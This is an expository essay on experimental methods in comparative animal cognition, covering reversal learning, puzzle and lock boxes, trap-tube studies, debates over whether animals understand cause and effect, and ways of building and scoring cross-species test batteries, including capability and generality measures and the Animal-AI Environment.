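Repeatedly switching which location holds the food helps to show whether an animal has learned that the food sometimes moves. An animal that simply relearns the location after each reversal will make about as many errors at the tenth reversal as at the first. One that has learned that the food sometimes moves can switch after a single unrewarded choice, so it should make fewer errors as the reversals continue.

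The timing of the errors also matters. A long run of red choices straight after the change suggests the animal is stuck on the old rule, while scattered errors later suggest it is having trouble learning the new one. Researchers have to train every animal to the same standard on the first rule, because an animal that barely learned it has little to unlearn.

### A box with four ways in

*Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use of Kea and New Caledonian Crows* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2011) used a multi-access box to compare two birds with a reputation for cleverness. Kea are mountain parrots from New Zealand that are not known to use tools in the wild. New Caledonian crows make stick tools to fish larvae out of wood.

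The box was a transparent cube, 23 cm along each side, with food on a pole in the middle. At first, a bird could get the food in any of four ways. It could pull a string tied to the food, pull a hook to open a window and reach in, drop a marble down a chute to knock the food off the pole, or push the food off with a stick through a small hole. Once a bird used one method reliably, which usually meant succeeding with it in eight trials in a row or nine out of ten, the researchers blocked that method. They also rearranged the walls before each trial so that a bird could not simply return to the same side.

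Six kea and four crows took the test. A fifth crow did not reach the test because it would not take food from the box during familiarisation.

| Method | Kea that mastered it (of 6) | Crows that mastered it (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| String | 6 | 4 |
| Window | 6 | 1 |
| Marble | 6 | 2 |
| Stick | 1 | 3 |

The kea were also quicker to change methods. After the researchers blocked the string, the kea mastered a second method in an average of 1.3 sessions, while the three crows that managed it took between 2 and 11.

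Much of this difference came from how the birds explored. Every kea touched all four devices and both kinds of tool in its first session, and the kea pulled and tore at the box so hard that one broke the top. The crows hardly touched anything except the string. Later they preferred to investigate with a stick, which was a poor way to discover how the window opened because poking a hook does not reveal that it needs pulling. The only crow that learned to open the window still fetched a stick each time to knock the food out, although it could have put its head in and taken the food directly.

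Beak shape also affected how well the birds could use sticks. A crow can hold a stick straight out in front of it, but a kea's curved beak makes this very difficult. Kermit, the one kea that succeeded, held one end of the stick against the hole with his foot while he moved his beak to the other end, then pushed the stick through. The other five also tried to use sticks, so they may have understood what to do but failed because they couldn't steer them.

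The kea could be stubborn as well. After the researchers blocked the chute, five of the six kept trying to use the marbles until the researchers took the marbles away. The same birds had abandoned the string quickly, so a single flexibility score for each species would be misleading. The ranking also depends on which methods the researchers chose, since the crows would have come out ahead with only the string and the stick.

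### Locks that open only in order

A lockbox has several mechanisms that block one another, so the animal has to open them in a fixed order. In 2013, Alice Auersperg and others gave ten Goffin's cockatoos, small white parrots from Indonesia, a box with a nut behind a clear door held shut by five locks. The bird had to remove a pin, a screw and a bolt, then turn a wheel and slide a latch. One bird opened all five locks without help in five sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five others did it after watching a trained bird or after practising with the locks added one at a time. Once a bird had opened a lock, it rarely failed on that lock again.

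A bird could have learned this as a fixed routine, so the researchers then removed locks, changed their order or made some of them useless. The birds adjusted in most of these tests. If the screw was missing, for example, the pin no longer held anything in place, and a bird that understood this could ignore the pin and start with the bolt. Adjusting to these changes is better evidence of flexibility than opening the original box, but a bird might also succeed with a simpler method, starting at the lock nearest the nut and moving back one lock whenever something wouldn't budge. It would then skip useless locks at the far end without working out why they didn't matter. On the complete box, though, its first few touches would be on locks that could not yet move, so researchers could distinguish the two methods by recording every touch.

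In *Mouse lockbox*, Boon, Andresen and colleagues (2025) recorded touches in this kind of detail. They gave 12 mice a 3D-printed box with a lever, a stick, a ball and a sliding door, which the mice had to operate in that order. Only three mice solved it in their first trial, which lasted up to 30 minutes. The mice then practised on each mechanism separately for 11 trials. When they got the full box back, nine of the 12 solved it at once, and success rates stayed high in later trials.

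This looks like learning the sequence, but mice could improve just as sharply by getting better at handling the parts. Suppose a mouse touches the four mechanisms at random, so that one touch in four is at the mechanism it needs to open next. If such a touch opens the mechanism with probability *s*, the mouse needs an average of 4/*s* touches per step, or 16/*s* for the whole box. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the total from 160 touches to 40, although the mouse has learned nothing about the order. (The calculation ignores mechanisms that the mouse accidentally closes again.)

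To look for a strategy, Boon and colleagues compared two models of what the mice touched. In the random model, a mouse preferred some mechanisms but ignored which ones were already open. In the other, it explored on a fraction ε of its touches and otherwise went to the correct mechanism. If it explored all four mechanisms equally, its chance of touching the correct one would be 1 − ε + ε/4, which is 70% when ε is 0.4 and 25% when ε is 1.

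The random model fitted whole trials better. But for the part of each trial after the lever and stick were open, the strategic model fitted increasingly well over successive trials, and ε fell. The researchers also simulated mice that improved in handling, in strategy, in both or in neither. Handling accounted for most of the improvement, but only the simulation in which both improved reproduced the real mice's learning curve.

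The mice may therefore have learned the steps near the end of the sequence without learning the whole sequence. Animals often learn the step closest to a reward first, since the reward follows it immediately. Alternatively, the mice may have gone to the last mechanisms because these were nearer the food. Boon and colleagues suggest changing the order or the mechanisms in future studies, which would help test this.

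### Whether a visible mechanism prevents rigid habits

Captive primates often keep using an old method when a better one becomes available. Harrison and Whiten (2018), for instance, found that chimpanzees showed limited behavioural flexibility in a changing tool task. One explanation is that the animals could not see how the apparatus worked, so they had no reason to expect another method to succeed. Jacobson and Hopper (2019) tested this idea by giving chimpanzees and gorillas a device with all its working parts in view.

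The device was a clear upright tube with five rods through it and food resting on one of them. Once an ape had pulled out every rod below the food, the food fell out of the bottom. In the first phase, four rods were below the food and one was above it, and an efficient ape left the top rod alone. In the second phase, only two rods were below the food. All 13 apes became efficient and adjusted to the change, and 11 were efficient on their first trial.

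Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairly flexible*, repeated the experiment with 18 capuchins and five squirrel monkeys. At first the monkeys did worse than the apes. Six of the 23, all capuchins, were efficient on the first trial, which is hardly better than chance, because pulling the rods in random order would leave the top rod until last one time in five. Eventually 17 capuchins and one squirrel monkey passed the first phase. After about 100 trials, the other five monkeys were still mostly starting at the top and pulling out every rod.

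The results were much clearer in the second phase, when at least 14 of the 18 monkeys began their first trial by pulling out the bottom two rods. A monkey would do this by chance one time in ten. Sixteen monkeys became consistently efficient. The other two, both older male capuchins, were still pulling unnecessary rods after 50 trials.

However, a monkey could pass both phases by always pulling the rod that the food is resting on. Following this rule removes the four lower rods from the top down in the first phase and the lower two in the second. The monkey would not need to change its method, so its success would not show flexibility. In the second phase, the monkeys pulled the rods in the order this rule predicts in a median of 89% of trials. Russell and colleagues point out that the monkeys sometimes used other efficient orders, so they did not always follow the rule. The rule explains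 the gorillas' behavior less well, since they usually started with the lowest rod.

The experiment also had no version in which the mechanism was hidden, so researchers cannot tell whether the monkeys were flexible because they could see the mechanism or because this task was easier than the ones in which other primates seemed rigid. Harrison and Whiten's task, for example, required a tool. A fair comparison would use the same rods in a clear tube and an opaque one. Adding useless rods beneath the food, which Russell and colleagues also suggest, would help show what the monkeys had understood.

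### Persistence, variety and fear of novelty

An animal that keeps trying will open more boxes than one that gives up, even if neither understands how latches work. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 33% for 20 attempts and 87% for 100.

Persistence helps only if one of the animal's movements can open the box. An animal that only pushes at a door it has to pull will never get in, however long it tries, but one that also pulls, bites and twists may succeed quite soon. A frightened animal makes few attempts of any kind. Persistence, range of movements and fear all affected the birds at the multi-access box, where the kea handled the devices forcefully and in many ways while the crows kept their distance.

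These influences complicate a well-known comparison of zoo animals. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and others reported tests of 140 animals from 39 species of carnivore, including bears, big cats, otters and hyenas. Each animal had 30 minutes to slide back a bolt and open a metal box containing food it liked. The researchers varied the box size to suit the animals. Forty-nine animals (35%) from 23 species opened the box. Bears did best, at nearly 70%, and none of the meerkats or mongooses succeeded.

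Species with larger brains for their body mass did better. Neither a species' group size nor the researchers' measure of dexterity predicted success. The group size result counts against the idea that social life made carnivores good at solving problems.

The brain-size result does not show what the larger brains contributed. They might have helped the animals learn how the bolt worked, or made them more persistent or more inventive in their movements. Some researchers would reasonably count persistence and inventiveness as part of problem-solving ability, but neither is the same as understanding a bolt. The study also averaged fewer than four animals per species, so one timid or unusually determined individual could change a species' success rate considerably. Because the box could be opened in only one way, the test measured whether an animal could find one solution, but not whether it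 could then find another.

Researchers can allow for these influences by recording how soon an animal approaches, how long it works and how many kinds of movement it tries, then comparing animals that are similar in all three. They can also let each animal get used to the apparatus first. Auersperg and colleagues gave their crows practice trials until the birds took food from the open box within three minutes, but the crows were still more cautious than the kea.

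### The trap-tube

The trap-tube was designed to test whether an animal understands why its actions work, which none of these boxes tests well. It is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a hole in the middle that leads to a small trap. The animal uses a stick to push the food out. If the food is to the left of the trap, the animal has to insert the stick at the right-hand end, so that the food moves left and comes out. Inserting it at the left-hand end pushes the food into the trap.

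Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, gave the trap-tube task to four capuchins that could already push food out of an ordinary tube. Each had 140 trials, and three stayed at chance. The fourth learned to avoid the trap, but she could have done so with the simple rule of putting the stick in at the end further from the food, which always worked because the trap was in the middle.

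When the researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch anything, she went on avoiding it. This is some evidence that she did not know what the trap did, though not strong evidence, because avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage. Even an animal that understood the trap would have no reason to change its habit.

Moving the trap off-centre is a better way to detect the distance rule. Suppose the tube is 10 cm long, with the food 6 cm from the left end and the trap 7 cm from the same end. The food still has to move left, so the animal should insert the stick from the right. But the right end is now 4 cm from the food and the left end is 6 cm away, so an animal that chooses the further end will push the food into the trap.

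*Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reported that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, and a second experiment ruled out the distance rule. The researchers concluded that the results favoured an understanding of cause and effect. But the two chimpanzees might have learned to push the food away from the hole, which works wherever the hole is. An animal could learn that rule from seeing food disappear, without understanding why things fall.

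#### Taking away the tool

Using the stick may have made the problem harder. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) gave eight chimpanzees a version that did not require a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials. In earlier studies, only one or two chimpanzees had learned to do so.

*The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* offers a possible explanation. Apes that moved food through a maze with a finger did better than apes that used a tool. The tool users never learned to avoid the traps, but apes that had already learned about the traps had no trouble when they later had to use a tool. Tracking how the tool relates to the food, as well as how the food relates to the trap, may take up too much attention while an ape is still learning. If so, the original trap-tube test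 underestimated what apes could learn about traps.

Removing the need to insert a tool also lets researchers test animals that don't use tools. In *Non-tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, Tebbich, Seed and colleagues (2007) placed the stick in the tube beforehand, so a rook only had to choose which end to pull. Three of the seven rooks learned to avoid the trap, but none of the three passed the two transfer tests that followed. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the birds had understood the trap.

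In a later experiment, rooks faced a tube with two traps, only one of which would catch the food. Seven of eight solved it quickly, and all seven still succeeded when the researchers changed how the tube looked. But only one of the seven, a female, passed both of two further tasks that had no visual feature in common with each other and the earlier tubes. Similarly, only one of Seed and colleagues' eight chimpanzees transferred its solution to two tasks without a shared visual cue.

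Most of these animals had probably learned what a good or bad trap looks like. They may also have understood more, since a new apparatus can confuse or frighten an animal enough to make it fail a transfer test. The exceptional rook and chimpanzee are harder to interpret, because they might have either understood the traps or noticed some similarity that the researchers had missed.

### Can any such test show causal understanding?

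Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, argue that even a perfect result on a transfer test would not show which of two kinds of reasoning an animal used. First-order reasoning uses relations the animal can perceive, such as food vanishing when it reaches a hole. Higher-order reasoning uses abstract ideas, such as gravity or force, that explain what different cases have in common. First-order reasoning can still be flexible and intelligent.

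They illustrate the argument with an experiment on seven chimpanzees that had used ropes and other tools for most of their lives. Food sat on a sliding block with a peg, and a rope ran round the peg with both sides in reach. When the rope was tied in a loop, the chimpanzees could pull the block towards them by either side or both, and they got the food every time. When the rope was untied, pulling only one end made the rope slip off the peg, so they had to hold both ends.

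Only two of the seven got the food on their first trial with the untied rope, and only one did on the second. By the fourth trial, five had learned either to grasp both ends at once or to grab the second end before it slid out of reach. They could have done this just by learning that pulling one end fails and pulling both ends works, so their success doesn't show that they had worked out how a rope transmits force.

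Learning in so few trials doesn't rule this out, because a chimpanzee watching the far end of a rope slide away may learn several things in a single trial. Even success on the first trial wouldn't be decisive, because these chimpanzees had handled ropes for nearly 20 years.

The general argument starts from the premise that an animal can have first-order reasoning alone, but can't have higher-order reasoning without it, because it needs to perceive the objects it reasons about. To show that an animal has both, a task must look familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but unfamiliar enough that perceived similarities can't explain the animal's success. Povinelli and Henley say that researchers have no principled way to find this middle ground and rely on their own intuitions about what will seem new to an animal.

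Povinelli and Henley apply the argument to impressive results from an earlier study. Great apes that could pull up hanging containers learned to prefer the heavier ones, which held food, but did worse when colour showed where the food was. Povinelli and Henley agree that the apes were more sensitive to weight than to an arbitrary colour. But they argue that apes have evolved to notice effort and have lifted things all their lives, so the apes could have learned to prefer heavier containers without an abstract idea of weight.

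Orangutans have also spat water into a tube to raise a peanut that was out of reach. They may have understood that the peanut would float, or they may have been trying to touch it with the water, as they would with a stick, and then repeated what worked.

Povinelli and Henley's conclusion covers experiments that give animals objects and measure how well or how quickly the animals master them. They leave open whether another kind of experiment could do better, and they do not claim to have proved that chimpanzees lack higher-order reasoning.

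#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that researchers rarely need a result that only one explanation could produce, because a result can support one explanation more than another while both remain possible. If an animal with only first-order reasoning had a 10% chance of passing a certain transfer test at the first attempt, and an animal with higher-order reasoning had a 50% chance, a pass would multiply the odds in favour of higher-order reasoning by five.

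This weakens the claim that no pattern of results could matter, but it does not answer the most difficult part of the argument, because nobody knows how to justify the 10%. That figure depends on how similar the old and new tasks look to the animal, which Povinelli and Henley say researchers cannot measure. Researchers could make some progress by testing which changes in appearance the animal ignores, then using the results to predict its choices before giving it the transfer test. If the predictions failed repeatedly, the first-order explanation would lose support.

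Povinelli and Henley are less convincing when they reject the complaint that first-order explanations are ad hoc, or made up to fit each result. They answer that such an explanation is available in every case, including future ones. *Towards ending the animal cognition war* (Starzak and Gray, 2021) describes why critics see this as a weakness. If someone can construct an associative explanation after any outcome, the general claim that animals learn by association predicts no particular outcome. The claim could still be true, but an experiment can support only a specific version that predicts in advance what the animal will do.

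Povinelli and Henley also say that if first-order reasoning is enough to produce a result, higher-order reasoning has no role in explaining it. This resembles the strong version of Morgan's Canon. Fitzpatrick's objection applies here too, because researchers should stay neutral when both explanations fit.

Salay (2022), in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge*, agrees that tool tasks cannot establish higher-order reasoning but accuses Povinelli and Henley of a double standard. They want researchers to start by studying how higher-order reasoning affects what human adults do, which assumes that people have a built-in capacity for it. But a person could also have learned to use a rope from perceived relations alone. Salay proposes that people's more abstract thinking may come from simple processes supported by language and other social practices. If so, people may differ from other animals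 partly because of what they learn from one another. This objection undermines Povinelli and Henley's account of people more than their criticism of animal experiments.

Starzak and Gray suggest measuring where an animal gets causal information, how well it combines different pieces of information, and how flexibly it uses them, instead of asking whether it has causal understanding. Researchers disagree about what causal understanding requires, so they can accept the same results and still answer that question differently. New Caledonian crows, for example, learn readily from the effects of their own actions and can judge an object's weight by watching it move in a breeze, but they show no ability to imitate other crows. *Folks physics for crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews growing evidence that these crows do not reason about causes they can't observe, though they could still be very good at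 using the causes they can observe.

In an ordinary transfer test, the apparatus looks different but the solution stays much the same. Starzak and Gray also want tests in which the animal has to change its solution. For instance, an animal that has learned to keep food away from a trap might have to push food into one to get it. The animal would fail if it relied on a habit of avoiding holes, but knowing what holes do would help it.

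Povinelli and Henley could still explain success in terms of perceived relations, since the animal has seen where food goes when it reaches a hole. But the test would show whether the animal could use that information for a new purpose, which is worth knowing whatever the ability is called. Halina also thinks that behaviour often has several possible explanations, and recommends combining signature testing, which compares errors as well as successes, with evidence from neuroscience. A more practical problem is that Starzak and Gray have not worked out how to turn an animal's performance on such different tasks into comparable scores.

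## Assembling a battery and scoring a single animal

To compare an animal's results on mazes, boxes and blocks, researchers have to choose tasks so that one irrelevant weakness doesn't lower every score. They also need a single scale of difficulty for all the tasks.

### Choosing the tasks

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) sets out three principles for a single experiment on animals. The animal must already have the basic abilities and motivation that the task depends on but does not test, such as being able to move around and wanting the food. Success must require the ability under test. Researchers must remove or control anything else that could affect the result, such as the smell of food in a maze.

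Tasks that are individually sound can still share an incidental demand, something they all require but none is meant to measure. Suppose two capuchins each work out 80% of the problems in a battery, but every apparatus has the same stiff handle. One capuchin can operate the handle 95% of the time and the other only half the time, so they score 76% and 40% on every task. The first would look consistently cleverer to a researcher, although the two differ only in grip.

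If one task requires an animal to walk to a place, another to touch a screen and a third to pull a cord, a weak grip should lower only the third score. Researchers can also measure directly how hard each apparatus is to operate by including a version with no puzzle to solve, such as a box with an unlocked door.

Some incidental demands, such as the need for restraint, are hard to spot. Tecwyn and colleagues think this need may have hindered apes in the first version of the paddle-box. Schubiger and colleagues report that great apes did better in the trap-tube task when a wider tube let them rake the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. Pushing food away may also require restraint, so a battery with both original tasks could measure restraint twice.

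A battery needs several tasks for each ability, because an animal's score on any one task also depends on the quirks of the apparatus. A rat in an eight-arm maze can avoid the arms it has already emptied by remembering them, or by always moving to the next arm on the left. That habit wouldn't help it in a second memory task that uses cups. Beyret and colleagues describe the growing use of "mini test batteries", in which a few different tasks test one ability.

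Scores also need to be stable to describe an individual. Schubiger and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees repeated 13 tasks after two years. Their performance was fairly stable overall, although they improved on four physical tasks and got worse on a social one. In the tamarin battery, scores from different sessions of the same task correlated rather weakly, so one session would be a poor basis for judging a tamarin.

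The number of options can also affect how well an animal does. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine containers than with two, although a guess succeeds 11% of the time with nine and 50% with two. Schubiger and colleagues suggest that the monkeys paid more attention because guessing rarely worked with nine containers. More options also make success better evidence that the animal remembers. An animal that guesses gets five trials in a row right one time in 32 with two containers, but one time in 59,049 with nine.

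Finally, the tasks should run from trivial to nearly impossible. Researchers who study differences between animals usually leave out items that all or none of the animals solve, because they don't separate one animal from another. Those items are useful for scoring a single animal, since one that fails trivial items and solves hard ones is quite different from one that does the reverse. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* describes a simple way to grade puzzle boxes, by the number of movements needed to open them. Four of its 11 boxes needed one movement, four needed two, and three needed three or more.

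### Breaking a puzzle into its parts

Counting the movements in a puzzle doesn't show what an animal has to know to solve it. Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2012), in *What cognitive strategies do orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) use*, gave three orangutans a tube that seemed to require them to consider many obstacles at once. A walnut started in the middle, and the ape rolled it left or right through finger holes. On one side the walnut passed over a small gap and then a medium one, both too narrow for it to fall through. On the other side it passed over a medium gap and then fell through a large one. The trap under the large gap opened either towards the ape, who got the walnut, or towards the experimenter, who took it away. Each end of the tube was either open or closed. The orangutans saw 64 different layouts once each, and in every layout only one direction was correct.

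*Biological and artificial cognition* (2012) used this tube to demonstrate a general method. Researchers divide a problem into its components, then build one model of cause and effect in the apparatus and another of the information available to the animal. The study ran its models in planning software and compared the results with the orangutans'.

Even a rough analysis on paper shows that the traps under the smaller gaps never matter. On the side with the large gap, the walnut always falls before it reaches the end, so only the direction of the trap under that gap matters. On the other side, it always reaches the end, so all that matters is whether that end is open.

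The ape doesn't need to check both sides, either. Only one direction is correct, so if the trap on one side opens towards the ape, the end on the other side must be closed. An ape could therefore solve all 64 layouts by moving the walnut towards the large gap if the trap there opens towards the ape, and away from the gap otherwise. Without the irrelevant details, there are only four problems, depending on which side the large gap is on and which way its trap faces.

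A cruder rule also does well. Tecwyn and colleagues simulated an ape that moved the walnut towards the open end if only one was open, and guessed otherwise. This rule is always right in the half of the layouts with exactly one open end and right half the time in the rest, so it should succeed 75% of the time on average. Ten simulations gave scores between 64% and 81%.

Of the three orangutans, Amos scored 80%, Sandy 67% and Silvia 39%. Amos and Sandy did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the crude rule could have produced both scores. The layouts where both ends were the same are more informative, because the rule gives no answer there. On these, Sandy scored 47% and Amos scored 69%, and Amos's score narrowly missed statistical significance. Amos may have used the gaps and traps as well as the ends, but there is no sign that Sandy did. As with the greedy rule in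 Sokoban, the best simple rule is a much harder baseline to beat than guessing.

Researchers can also take an animal's score apart. Baum, Rössler and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin’s Cockatoos*, gave three cockatoos a lockbox with a wheel, a bar and a door. They split the time each bird took to open it into three factors:

time = (touches on the correct part) × (total touches per correct touch) × (average time between touches)

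The number of correct touches a bird needs reflects how skilfully it handles the locks, the number of touches it makes per correct touch reflects how well it chooses what to touch, and the time between touches reflects how engaged it is. Suppose one bird needs 100 correct touches and makes a touch every 6 seconds, while another needs 50 and makes a touch every 12 seconds. If both make three touches for every correct one, both take 30 minutes, although the second is more skilful and less engaged.

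The real birds took from just under an hour to about an hour and a half to succeed for the first time, and became much faster after that. No single factor accounted for the improvement. The formula is true by definition, so it can't explain why a bird improved, but it does show which factors to examine.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with a curve. Let *h* be the difficulty of a problem and ψ(*h*) the share of problems of that difficulty that the animal solves, from 0 to 1. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

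Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

An animal that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Adding easy problems to the test would raise its average score but not its capability.

To measure generality, they also calculate the first moment of the curve, *M*, which gives more weight to success on harder problems:

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

For a given capability, *M* is smallest when the animal solves all the easiest problems and then stops. In that case, *M* is exactly Ψ²/2. The spread, *S*, measures how far the animal departs from that pattern:

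*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/*S*. Because spread depends on the length of the difficulty scale, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the animal succeeds only on the easiest problems, 0 if its success rate is the same at every difficulty, and −1 if it succeeds only on the hardest.

Three invented animals attempt problems with difficulties from 0 to 10.

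| What the animal solves | Ψ | *M* | *S* | Generality (1/*S*) | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the second animal, 2*M* − Ψ² is 50 − 25 = 25, so the spread is √25 = 5. All three animals have the same capability, and they also have the same average score if the test has equally many problems at each difficulty. Only the first animal has all its successes on the easiest problems. A real animal's success rate is more likely to fall gradually as difficulty rises. If it fell in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10, capability would still be 5 and the spread would be about 2.9.

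The second animal's result is ambiguous. If half the problems at each difficulty are mazes, it might solve every maze and no puzzle boxes. Or it might be guessing between two options every time, in which case its capability of 5 reflects no ability. Researchers have to correct for chance and look at each type of task separately before they interpret a flat curve.

A subject can have high capability but low generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well people and simple computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked only for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed easy ones with a different pattern, so they had high capability but lower generality than most of the people.

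### Results from people and rats

The researchers gave 496 people 23 of Elithorn's mazes, in which the player tries to collect as many dots as possible on a route through a lattice. They derived each maze's difficulty from properties such as its size, dot density and number of steps. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of the people had a value below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. Some of them may have used a strategy such as staying near the middle, which works on some mazes and fails on others at any level of difficulty.

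No single statistical factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the results, so the group had no dominant factor like g. Some individuals were still very general. Capability (how far up the scale people could get) and generality (how consistent they were) were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

The rats came from an earlier experiment on memory for smells. On each trial, a rat had to tell a new odour from one it had already smelled, and by the end it had smelled up to 72 odours. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of earlier odours. Mean normalised generality for the ten rats was only 0.28, and most had nearly flat curves.

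The low figure shows that the number of odours did not predict well when a rat would fail, not that the rats had poor memories. A rat that was right 90% of the time at every difficulty would have a normalised generality of zero, the same as one that guessed. This is a problem for the usual score on this task, the number of correct answers in a row from the start, minus one, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. A rat that was right three times, made one mistake and was then right 60 times would score 2.

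### Where the difficulty scale comes from

The measure can be no more accurate than the ranking of the problems by difficulty. Reversing the difficulty scale would make the third animal in the worked example a perfect generalist, even though it had solved the same problems. Its capability would still be 5, but its spread would fall from 7.07 to zero.

This objection is serious if the ranking is based on human performance. If researchers order problems by how often people fail them, a rat that finds smell problems easy and visual problems hard would solve some problems ranked as hard and fail others ranked as easy. It would appear erratic only because its order of difficulty differs from that of people. The measure would then have an anthropocentric bias even if every apparatus suited the rat perfectly.

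Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish between difficulty derived from the task, such as the size of a maze, and difficulty derived from the subjects, such as how many of them fail. They used both kinds and got rather different results.

| Task | Subjects | Source of the difficulty scale | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | The task | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people | The task | 0.45 |
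| Odour memory | 10 rats | The task | 0.28 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | The orangutans' ranks | 0.74 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | A reference distribution of scores | 0.91 |

The high generality figures for the orangutans and the Primate Cognition Test Battery are partly a product of the scoring method, so this table doesn't show that orangutans are more general than people. For the orangutans, a success meant ranking above a threshold on a task, and a higher threshold counted as more difficult. An orangutan in the top tenth is also in the top half, so within one task it can never pass a hard threshold and fail an easier one. Only differences between tasks can lower its generality. The scale for the Primate Cognition Test Battery works in a similar way.

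Scales derived from the subjects also depend on which subjects are tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that with computer programs it is easy to add many copies of one odd subject, which can change the scale so much that the other subjects look odd instead. Similarly, testing 50 pigeons and five octopuses would produce a scale that mostly reflects what pigeons find hard.

A scale derived from the task stays the same whoever takes part, but someone has to decide which properties of the task count. If they choose the ones that best predict people's mistakes, human performance still determines the scale. The odour task may be an example, because it borrows the idea of a memory span from research on people. The study that supplied the data suggested that the task may not involve the same processes as human working memory.

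Two scales derived from the task can also disagree. In a test of 419 computer programs that identified irises from measurements of their petals and sepals, capability and generality correlated at −0.32 on one scale and 0.11 on another. For the letter series, difficulty came from a mathematical measure of how much computation each series requires. People's success followed this measure moderately well, although it uses no data about people. That is encouraging, but letters are a human invention, so the same measure may not work for a crow.

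I think the task is the better source, provided researchers fix the scale before the main test and check it on other animals of each species. They should also repeat the calculation with a second reasonable scale. If an animal is consistent on only one of them, that consistency may be due mainly to the choice of scale.

### One arena for several kinds of subject

The Animal-AI Environment is a virtual arena meant to give very different subjects the same problems. It has walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and rewards that stand in for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes 900 tasks based on animal experiments, covering spatial reasoning, memory, number and tool use. People and computer programs have both used the arena, and its designers hope the controls are simple enough for primates too. But the same task can still make different demands.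 An animal already knows that solid objects block its way, while a program may first have to learn this in the arena, so Beyret and colleagues provided a separate playground for training. Voudouris and colleagues reported that some experiments were too hard for the leading programs of the time, but AI has advanced so much since then that this result doesn't show what current systems can do.

### An illustrative battery for four species

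The following battery for a rat, a crow, a capuchin and an octopus is invented for illustration, and its numbers are not results. Its three types of puzzle all measure the ability to make a series of correct choices when mistakes can't be undone. A claim about broad intelligence would require testing other abilities as well.

| Puzzle | What the animal does | Transfer version |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Explores the open maze, eats once at the goal, then returns to the start. On the scored run, one-way doors close behind it at each fork. | A new starting point, so the old turns are wrong |
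| Lockbox | Chooses between two cords at each stage. One is attached to the bolt, and pulling the loose one jams the box. | Rigid rods instead of cords |
| Block tray | Pushes a block carrying food along grooves. At each fork, one branch leads on and the other ends in a pit. | The final pit now delivers the food to the animal, and the far exit is closed |

As in Sokoban, a wrong push in the block tray can make the puzzle unsolvable, because a ratchet under each groove stops an animal with hands or suckers from pulling the block back.

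Each species needs its own version of the equipment. The rat runs through low tunnels, the crow and the capuchin walk along wider corridors, and the octopus crawls through flooded ones. The rat pulls the cords with its teeth, the crow with its beak, the capuchin with a hand and the octopus with an arm. In every version, the animal can see or feel whether a cord is attached, and colour is never the only clue.

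Researchers have adapted the trap-tube in this way. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a version for pet dogs, which don't use sticks. The dogs pulled down a handle at either end to tilt the tube and roll out the food. A harmless trap on the other side looked the same as the real one, so a dog couldn't succeed just by avoiding whatever looked like a trap. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a flat table on which parrots reached through wire mesh and pushed a food container along with their beaks.

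The battery has five levels, and the level number is how many two-way choices the animal must get right in a row. On any of the puzzles, an animal choosing at random therefore succeeds half the time at level 1 and one time in 32 at level 5. Each level has 24 trials, with eight new layouts for each of the three puzzles.

| Level | Chance of success at random | Expected successes in 24 trials |
|---|---|---|
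| 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 2 | 25% | 6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.75 |

The correct option is on the left in a random half of the choices and nearer the food in a random half, so an animal that favors one side or follows the greedy rule does no better than chance on average. If *p* is the animal's success rate and *c* the chance rate, the corrected score is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). An animal that solves 18 of the 24 trials at level 1, where the chance rate is 50%, has a success rate of 75% and a corrected score of 50%.

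Before level 1, every animal gets a version of each puzzle that involves no choice. If an octopus won't pull the only cord available, the researchers record its lockbox score as missing, since a zero would suggest that it had tried and failed. The transfer versions come last, at levels 2 and 4. The researchers count only the first attempt at each layout and report those scores separately.

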